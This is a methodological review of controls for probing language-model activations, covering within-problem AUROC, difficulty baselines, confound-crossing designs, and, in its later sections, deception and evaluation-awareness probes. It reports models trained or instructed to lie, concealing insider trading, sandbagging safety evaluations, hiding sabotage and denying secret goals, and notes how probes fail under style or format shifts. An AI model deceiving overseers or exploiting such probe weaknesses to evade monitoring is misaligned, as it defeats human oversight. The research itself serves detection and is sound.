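A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score. Any two attempts at the same problem are therefore tied, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so the predictor's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5 however well it measures difficulty. The same is true of any probe on the last token of the question, because all attempts at a problem have the same activation there.

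Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Pairing each success with each failure gives 100 pairs. A score that depends only on the problem, 1 for the easy one and 0 for the hard one, ranks the success higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and ranks the failure higher in 1.

| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
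|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| hard | hard | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| easy | hard | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| hard | easy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, although the score contains no information about any attempt. The within-problem AUROC is 9/18 = 0.5, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82 = 0.99.

In datasets with many problems, same-problem pairs are a very small share of all pairs. If a model solves each of 100 problems half the time, with equal numbers of attempts, λ is 0.01. A probe could then rank the attempts within every problem perfectly and still have a pooled AUROC near 0.5, if its scores also shifted by a large arbitrary amount from problem to problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC compares only attempts at different problems.

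Only problems with both successful and failed attempts contribute to the within-problem figure, and they can be averaged in several ways. Weighting by the number of pairs gives the term in the formula and favours problems the model solves about half the time, while weighting by the number of failures favours hard problems. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, because attempts at the same problem are not independent.

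The success rate of a model's other attempts is a good difficulty measure in pooled data, but it is misleading within a problem. In the example, each right attempt at the easy problem has eight successes among the other nine attempts, while the wrong attempt has nine. The measure always ranks the wrong attempt higher, so its within-problem AUROC is 0. A regression that includes problem identity could infer the outcome directly from this measure, so the measure should not be a control variable in a within-problem test.

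### An early signal that disappears within problems

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early in a model's reasoning a probe can predict success. Qwen3-8B wrote one solution to each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. The probe used final-layer activations averaged over the last four tokens of the reasoning so far. After four tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A predictor combining next-token uncertainty and text length reached an AUROC of at most 0.59. David concluded that the model assesses its own chances within a few tokens.

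The study had no question-only baseline, but its results are enough to calculate a crude one. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A rule that predicts success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe distinguishes more than easy from hard, since its AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But each group mixes two levels and many topics, so this extra signal could be a finer measure of difficulty.

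More data of the same kind would not show whether the probe detects an internal state or the difficulty of the problem. The model always generated its most probable next token, so each question had only one solution, and different attempts at the same question could not be compared.

Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a public set of 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To get the activations, Bulut ran the solutions through a compressed copy of the model, whose most probable token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time. On eight solutions per problem, a probe applied after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919), close to David's 0.84.

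Bulut then scored the same probe within problems, using all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. These 5,632 solutions include 94% of the failures in the collection. The AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) when weighted by failures and 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562) when weighted by pairs. The table shows the failure-weighted results at six of the ten points tested. The last column shows results for a different probe, which Bulut trained after seeing the main results.

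| Tokens read | Pooled | Within problem | Within problem, trained on centred activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

The result at four tokens is strong evidence that the 0.849 comes from differences between problems. It is weaker evidence about whether attempts at the same problem differ internally, because many of them have probably hardly diverged after four tokens. There is more to detect at later points, but the pooled probe is so weak by then that its failure within problems is not very informative.

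The reconstruction also matches David's results only at the start. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while the reconstruction's was close to chance by token 16. The two studies used different models, and David's probe was trained on about 1,200 problems instead of at most 128. Bulut's explanation, that early activations echo the prompt and the echo fades, fits the reconstruction but not David's curve. We can't tell from David's design whether the later signal is about the attempt or the problem.

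A probe trained on pooled data may also miss a real difference between attempts, because differences between problems dominate its training. To address this, Bulut trained the centred probe in the table after subtracting each problem's mean activation from all its attempts, using some problems for training and others for testing. The AUROC was 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) after 32 tokens and below 0.54 at the other nine points. Probes trained on shuffled labels ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, so only the 32-token result was above that range, and only slightly.

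Separate probes for each of the 22 problems gave a clearer signal in three of them. After four tokens, the probes for those three had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78, although the best of 22 probes on shuffled labels could reach 0.76. These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. In the third, the lengths were similar, so the attempts differed in content. Problems that the model failed more than 80% of the time showed no such signal.

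### A pre-registered test and a ceiling for difficulty

Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The question-only baseline used the problem's human difficulty level, its topic, five counts of features such as characters and equation symbols, and which model was answering. The comparison added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as average next-token uncertainty and how far the hidden activation moved at each step. On held-out problems, the AUROC for predicting eventual success rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167.

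This doesn't rule out a useful early signal, since the interval includes a gain as large as 0.167. The test had only 33 attempts, and the baseline was already perfect for Gemma. Removing the human difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.828 to 0.914, a larger change than the effect under study. The test also used summaries of the activations rather than a probe on the activations themselves.

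The measurements of how well difficulty alone can predict correctness are more precise. For DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem gave the AUROC of 0.873 described earlier, usually based on only one other attempt. In the reconstruction data, with 255 other attempts per problem, the AUROC was 0.981, far above the probe's 0.849. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 questions gave 0.917, so difficulty alone can predict correctness well outside mathematics too.

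### Signals that remain between attempts

Kirin found the within-problem signal on logic questions in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only for answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

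The test on 73 held-out pairs mentioned earlier was fixed in advance and covered 43 questions. It gave an AUROC of 0.740 (interval 0.636 to 0.831). Scoring every answer with a probe that had not trained on its question gave an AUROC of 0.709 on 237 pairs (0.646 to 0.767). An earlier set of questions gave 0.68 on 209 pairs. These results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The signal seems to depend largely on timing. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Ranking pairs by when each answer stated its conclusion would get 78% right, better than the probe, although this information isn't yet available after 48 tokens. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. Two of Bulut's three problems showed the same pattern more strongly. But the reasoning models in Wang's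 study of visual puzzles wrote less when they succeeded than when they failed.

Most of this information was also in the visible text. A simple classifier based on the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, ranked 71.9% correctly, and a larger fine-tuned Qwen model ranked 61.6% correctly. Results on the first set of questions were less clear. The probe beat DeBERTa by 9.6 percentage points when Kirin scored all the pairs, but DeBERTa did slightly better on the 57 held-out pairs. A within-problem result can therefore show that a probe detects something about the attempt without showing that this information is missing from the text.

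The effect has not appeared elsewhere so far. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K (interval 45.0% to 61.3%) and 57% of 102 pairs on a sibling model of Ouro-RLTT, given the same logic questions (46.2% to 67.3%). Both intervals include chance, but neither rules out a modest signal.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, ran a much larger test on factual questions. Two reasoning models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, ten times per question. A linear probe, trained on other questions from TriviaQA, took as input the activation after the reasoning and just before the final answer. The table compares the probe's pooled and within-question AUROC with that of answer frequency, the share of the ten attempts that gave the same answer.

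| Model and questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
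| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

For each model, roughly 1,000 questions had mixed outcomes. On these, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, each with an interval of about ±0.02. This is the best evidence that a probe can detect something about individual attempts. But these AUROCs are much lower than the pooled ones, and the probe is applied after the reasoning, which may already state the answer. Answer frequency does about as well but requires ten attempts instead of one.

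A practical version of the same test is to use the probe to choose among several attempts at the same problem, which rewards only differences within that problem. Xi and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring attempt was about as accurate as a majority vote. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), the probe did worse than a majority vote. It separated right from wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B with a pooled AUROC of 0.953, but when used to choose among 12 solutions, it was right on 62% of problems, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

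Yuan and colleagues also compared five attempts at each of 50 problems. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 problems had both right and wrong attempts. With probes on complete solutions, wrong attempts had higher error scores than right ones by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations in four ordinary models, but not in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper's more striking result, an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, has no such control. The text baseline, at 0.59, used only the text of the first step, while the activations also carried information about the question. Problem difficulty could therefore explain some or all of the 0.20 gap.

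### When there is one attempt per problem

Many datasets have only one attempt per problem, and generating more can take a lot of compute. The next best control is to measure how much a probe adds to a question-only baseline. A researcher trains one predictor on features of the question and another on those features plus the activations, then compares them on the same held-out problems.

The comparison should use the combined predictor and not just subtract the baseline's AUROC from the probe's. On Kirin's second set of questions, the baseline and the hidden states did equally well separately, but combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (−0.006 to +0.109), because each contained information the other lacked. The result was fragile, since whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the questions were assigned to training folds. Across 31 assignments,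 the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

How the features are combined also matters. Kirin's earlier analyses compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of other features together into a few components, which left the other features with almost no weight. The combined predictor then behaved like the probe alone, so the comparison did not properly control for the baseline. Compressing only the activations fixed the problem.

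In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built a baseline from a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters. The model turns each question into a vector, which a classifier uses to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. The small model contains few facts and no information about Llama, but the baseline's AUROC was 0.83 on one dataset, ParaRel, and 0.67 to 0.70 on five others. The baseline could succeed by recognising topics that Llama is weak on, or yes-no questions that are easy to guess.

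A probe, a small neural network trained on Llama's own activations, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel, only 0.06 above the baseline. Seo and colleagues then tested both on topics absent from the training data. The baseline fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the difference grew to 0.13 even though the probe's own score dropped. Differences in AUROC depend on how well the baseline scores, so they are hard to compare across datasets.

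Seo and colleagues call the difference self-awareness, but it could also be a better measure of difficulty. Llama's activations may reflect how often a person's name appeared in its training data, which a small text model has no access to. The difference can't come from information about a particular attempt, because their probe uses the activation from before the answer.

The same limit applies to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which compares its probes with the best of four baselines. The baselines range from the words of the question to a set of features that includes its expected difficulty. Activations from Qwen3-1.7B added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy when predicting correct answers, which is within the variation between folds, and 7.4 points when distinguishing refusals from wrong answers. With Llama 3.2 3B, activations added 21 to 25 points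 when predicting correct answers on two other sets of factual questions. The Llama gain is too large to be noise, but it concerns which questions the model can answer, not how an attempt is going. Small gains are also less reliable because the paper takes the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

A stronger baseline for testing claims about the attempt includes the activation at the end of the question, which contains what the model has computed about the problem before it starts to answer. When Kirin added this activation to the baseline, the first 48 generated tokens still improved the AUROC by 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089). Some of this improvement may still come from the question, because Kirin's probe averages activations over both the prompt and the generated tokens.

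Setting a minimum gain in advance prevents a tiny improvement from counting as a discovery. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) required the probe to beat the baseline by at least 0.05. Their baseline used 11 features of the solution text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, rather than the question. The probe scored 0.81 on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while the baseline scored 0.78 and 0.77. The gains were statistically clear but below 0.05.

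### What these controls miss

Some internal states are the same in every attempt at a problem. At the end of a question, for example, a model might represent that it is unsure of the answer, or that the question looks like a test. Even a perfect probe for such a state would have a within-problem AUROC of 0.5. A null result within problems is therefore evidence against a signal that varies between attempts, but not against a signal of the model's overall confidence on the question. Comparing the probe with a question-only baseline can also miss this second kind of signal, because if the question's text predicts the model's confidence, a probe that does detect confidence may not improve on the baseline.

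Within-problem tests also leave out problems that the model always solves or always fails. Subhnil and colleagues restarted wrong solutions at many points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. For more than half of these solutions, the estimated chance of success was 10% or less before the model began reasoning. Problems this hard contribute few right-wrong pairs, so a within-problem AUROC mainly measures how well the probe works on problems of medium difficulty.

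Attempts at the same problem can still differ in difficulty, length and format. One attempt may take a harder route to the solution, so a probe could detect the difficulty of that route instead of doubt about it. Length and format can also affect the labels. When Kirin limited GSM8K answers to 224 tokens, only 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be graded were correct. Under the shorter limit, a probe that detected long-winded solutions would have seemed to detect mistakes.

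A baseline for the within-problem comparison can include length, wording and when a conclusion appears, just as a baseline for pooled data includes features of the question. If a state never varies within a problem, the researcher has to change the state while keeping the problem the same.

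## Building data in which the state and its confounds come apart

If a state doesn't vary between attempts at the same problem, the researcher has to build data in which the state and the difficulty each change while the other stays the same. In many published datasets, the two change together.

### Aliasing and the four-cell design

If a dataset contains only easy problems on which the model is confident and hard problems on which it is doubtful, the labels "confident" and "easy" agree on every example, so fitting a probe to either label gives the same probe. Collecting more examples of these two kinds doesn't separate the labels. A held-out test set of the same kinds can't show whether the probe detects confidence or difficulty, because a probe for either would do well on it.

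Separating a state from task difficulty requires data with all four combinations of the two: the state present or absent, on easy or hard problems. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and confidence adds 1 to the first and an easy problem adds 3 to the second.

| Cell | Mean activation | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, easy | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Confident, hard | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
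| Doubtful, easy | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Doubtful, hard | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher has only confident answers to easy problems and doubtful answers to hard ones, the difference in means is (1, 3). This direction separates the two groups perfectly, but it scores a doubtful answer to an easy problem far above a confident answer to a hard one. With all four combinations, the researcher can subtract the doubtful mean from the confident mean separately for easy and hard problems, then average the two differences. The result is (1, 0), which ignores difficulty.

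Very uneven cells can still distort the difference in means, even when every cell has some examples. With 90 confident and 10 doubtful examples among the easy problems, and the reverse among the hard ones, the plain difference in means is (1, 2.4), which scores doubtful answers to easy problems at 7.2 and confident answers to hard ones at 1. Giving the cells equal weight removes the error.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) works out which label an aliased direction follows. If the two labels have separate, additive effects on the activations, the direction from two cells is the sum of one component for each label. In the cells where the labels disagree, the gap in average score is the squared length of one component minus the squared length of the other. In the table, the scores are 9 and 1, so the gap is 3² − 1² = 8. The label that moves the activations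 further therefore determines which of these cells scores higher, even if the researcher named the probe after the other label.

Lu labels each answer by whether it is correct and whether the model, when asked afterwards, judges it correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors, with eight attempts per question. Lu took one right and one wrong answer from each question that had both, and dropped answers that the model judged with little confidence. After the early layers, the two-cell direction usually ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. A direction fitted to correctness alone did the same in all eight tests across the two subjects.

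Every question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty can't have produced that correctness direction. The result is encouraging for researchers trying to detect a model's confidence, because a probe trained on correctness labels tracked the model's own judgement. But it comes from a selected set of confident judgements and doesn't show how such a probe behaves on ordinary answers.

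Confident attempts at hard problems are rare, but they could come from problems that most other models fail and the model under study reliably solves. Doubt about easy problems is also rare, and a misleading suggestion in the prompt could produce it. The suggestion would then be confounded with doubt, so it is safer to induce doubt in several different ways.

### The ally and rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly an aliased probe can mislead. In the paper's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt assigns the letters to 0 and 1 anew so that neither letter is tied to a particular answer.

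On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer that the game prescribes. A probe fitted on ally trials to predict the true bit is therefore just as much a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Exchanging the positive and negative classes turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so the two AUROCs of any fixed score must sum to one:

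AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

This identity follows from the labels alone. An AUROC near zero for predicting the truth is equivalent to a nearly perfect AUROC for predicting the prescribed answer, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide what it knows.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in each run. The table gives results for some of the other models.

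| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
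| Mistral-7B, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. The probes fitted on their ally data mostly tracked the truth. Aliasing therefore doesn't determine which label a probe will follow on new data.

The comparison between the two probes is not quite fair, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350, and only the mixed probe trained on rival trials, the kind used in the test. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples. The larger sample seems unlikely to explain why a nearly perfect reversed ranking became a perfect correct one, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from separating the labels. It does show that the true bit was still linearly readable at the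 final layer.

Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it detected a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed. However, in a repeat of this experiment, in which the model lied on 54.5% of rival trials, the ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374, so the large reversal has so far appeared only with a stated bit.

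A probe trained on data where two labels coincide can also learn to follow the intended one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, where the model's answer matches the correct one, and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method closed 75% of the gap in AUROC between a probe for Bob's errors and a probe for the truth, where 100% would mean tracking the truth perfectly.

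That experiment is a useful model for work on difficulty because its fitting data included true and false examples at the same difficulty level, and its test changed both truthfulness and difficulty. Mallen and colleagues got their best results in the middle layers. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, so testing a single late layer could misrepresent both sets of results.

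### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts, training checkpoints or difficulty levels by fitting a new probe in each condition. A change in AUROC may then come from a change in the model's activations or in the probe.

Jayabahu separated these causes by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, froze it, and used it to score trials under the other 14. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on ally trials for each wording. On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the refitted probe's failure.

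Differences in behaviour didn't explain the spread either. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can also fail. When Jayabahu took mixed probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the version with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A study should therefore report results from both frozen and refitted probes. For example, if a confidence probe refitted on hard problems does worse than one fitted on easy problems, the model's confidence signal isn't necessarily weaker on hard problems. Scoring both sets of problems with one frozen probe would show whether the difference comes from the fit.

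### Confounds in format, source and wording

Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish reasoning types, but each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have used several other differences between the benchmarks. The abductive questions had two answer options, while the others had four. Difficulty also varied with the label, since the model answered 73% of the deductive questions correctly, 94% of the inductive ones and 91% of the abductive ones.

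Sahoo and colleagues tested which of these differences mattered. When they used only the two benchmarks with four options, accuracy remained nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that option count alone predicted the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy, which is probably a mistake. Option count identifies every abductive question, because only those have two options, and guessing between the other two types is right half the time, which gives 66.7% accuracy overall.

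Sahoo and colleagues subtracted the parts of the activations predicted by source, option count and response length, which was bound to reduce accuracy to chance. Removing what the source predicts gives all three benchmarks nearly the same mean activation, and when the class means are equal, the best weights for a logistic probe are zero. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only option count and length. Reasoning type would still be confounded with each benchmark's topics and vocabulary. Separating them would require new data, such as versions of one scenario that need different kinds of reasoning but share a format.

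Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset for evaluation awareness that crosses a prompt's purpose with its format. The usual contrast has only two of the four cells, benchmark questions and casual user chats. Devbunova filled the other two with casual prompts from an evaluation dataset and user chats that a language model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions. The table shows how often probes on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

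| Probe fitted on | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation prompts | Casual user chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The two-cell probe's predictions matched format rather than purpose in both cells where the two conflict. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova chose chats that matched the benchmark questions in length. Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure made almost no difference, so the probe responded to the template, not the tone.

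Devbunova concludes that the four-cell probe learned the concept of evaluation, but the data contain another confound. Both deployment cells came from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats, and neither evaluation cell did, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT material. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening turns of dialogues from a reasoning dataset, and a single opening turn gives little sign of being part of a test. The probe still classified all of them as evaluations, which makes the ShareGPT explanation more likely. Testing the probe on a source absent from the fitting data would help determine which explanation is right.

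The rewriting also introduced an artefact, because the language model filled in an answer field in some of the questions. The two-cell probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The leaked answers had therefore been hiding part of the format effect.

Another way to avoid format confounds is to write matched pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs in which both prompts have the same task, style, length and topic, and only the wording that indicates evaluation or deployment differs. This rules out difficulty as an explanation, but the pairs can't separate the state from the wording, and directions for evaluation awareness depend heavily on wording.

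One probe, intended to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it, had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing one tag from the prompts lowered it to 0.50, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length had little effect. The drop could mean that the probe detected only the tag, but a perfect belief probe would also have fallen to 0.50, because the tag was the model's only evidence of whether it was being monitored. A better test would include some prompts that convey the monitoring in other words, and others that keep the tag but state that it means nothing.

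### Deception probes on new data

Deception probes have had the most extensive transfer tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

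The training method based on instructions has an alias. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it, the researchers put the same factual statement in the model's mouth after an honest or a deceptive instruction, and train the probe to tell which instruction came first. The probe never trains on a lie that the model chose to tell. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the labels "deceptive instruction" and "the model lies" would agree if the model wrote its own answers:

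agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

When both instructions come with the same questions and the deceptive one calls for a lie on each, agreement is the share of trials in which the model obeys. If it always obeys, agreement is 1 and the label for the instruction is identical to the label for lying. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so agreement was 0.785. Only the other 21.5% of trials, in which the model disobeyed, can show which label a probe follows.

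Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard instruction probe on ten deception datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.689, with 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set of questions where the model knew the facts and was under pressure to misstate them. The probe also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In another example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already noted, in a passage Jayabahu quotes, that their probe partly responded to whether a scenario was related to deception at all.

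Changes of style can have a similar effect. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed.

An independent replication applied similar probes to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of the datasets from the original study. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on, the mean was 0.468. Only 11 of those 30 scores were below 0.5, but some were far below it. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones.

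Format is one possible cause, because the role-playing examples are free dialogue and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. A follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced the sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence that gave the chosen answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for a separately trained probe that used only the last four tokens. The replacement also removed the model's reasoning, so format may not be the only cause.

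These results don't refute the original ones, because the smaller models may never have been in a deceptive state. They only processed responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. Small models may also represent deception less clearly. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for deceptive arguments were at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% accurate in models above 7 billion.

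### Repairs through training data

Defenders of deception probes reply that many of these failures come from narrow training data. Kumar's results support this claim. Probes trained on text in several styles had mean AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in their training data.

Natarajan and colleagues instead matched the training instructions to particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best such probe for each dataset by its score on the test data raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, and the AUROC on the worst dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. A single probe, chosen in advance for all ten datasets, reached only 0.721. On synthetic data, where the kind of deception was known beforehand, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

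*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Many of them follow a four-cell design. The assistant first gives an honest or a deceptive answer, and then replies "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether it answered accurately. The label depends on whether the final reply is true. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, while "No" is the reverse. When the four cells are balanced, neither the word "Yes" nor the presence of an earlier lie predicts the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for length and number of messages, and included text from other models so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

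Probes trained on this dataset detected hidden sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, with an AUROC of up to 0.987. Results improved with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 rows. Because each smaller sample drew equally from all 28 families, this trend shows the benefit of more data, not of more varied data.

In Hollinsworth and colleagues' most direct test of a hidden state, two models with different secret goals both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The probe separated the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995, although the visible transcripts had the same structure. But because each model gave only one kind of denial, the probe could be detecting which model is speaking. Other comparisons avoid this problem by having one model deny both its own goal and goals it doesn't have. On that test, AUROCs were between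 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, and the lowest was 0.63. Denials of different goals differ in wording, but wording can't explain the result of the first test, where the denials were identical. Each test therefore controls for the main confound in the other.

Training on more varied data may not be enough for a detector to catch every kind of lie. Anthropic collected lies that open models told in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to classify them. These detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

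### A checklist for matched data

- List every label that could explain a high score, including difficulty, length, format, source and the wording of the prompt. Report how often each one agrees with the state label in the fitting data.
- Fill all four cells for each important confound and give them equal weight. If two labels agree on a share p of trials and a test needs n disagreements, it needs about n/(1 − p) trials in total. For 25 disagreements, that is 500 trials at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%.
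- Take the examples in each cell from several sources, and keep at least one source out of the fitting data for testing.
- Match length, topic and number of answer options across cells, and randomise which symbol stands for which answer.
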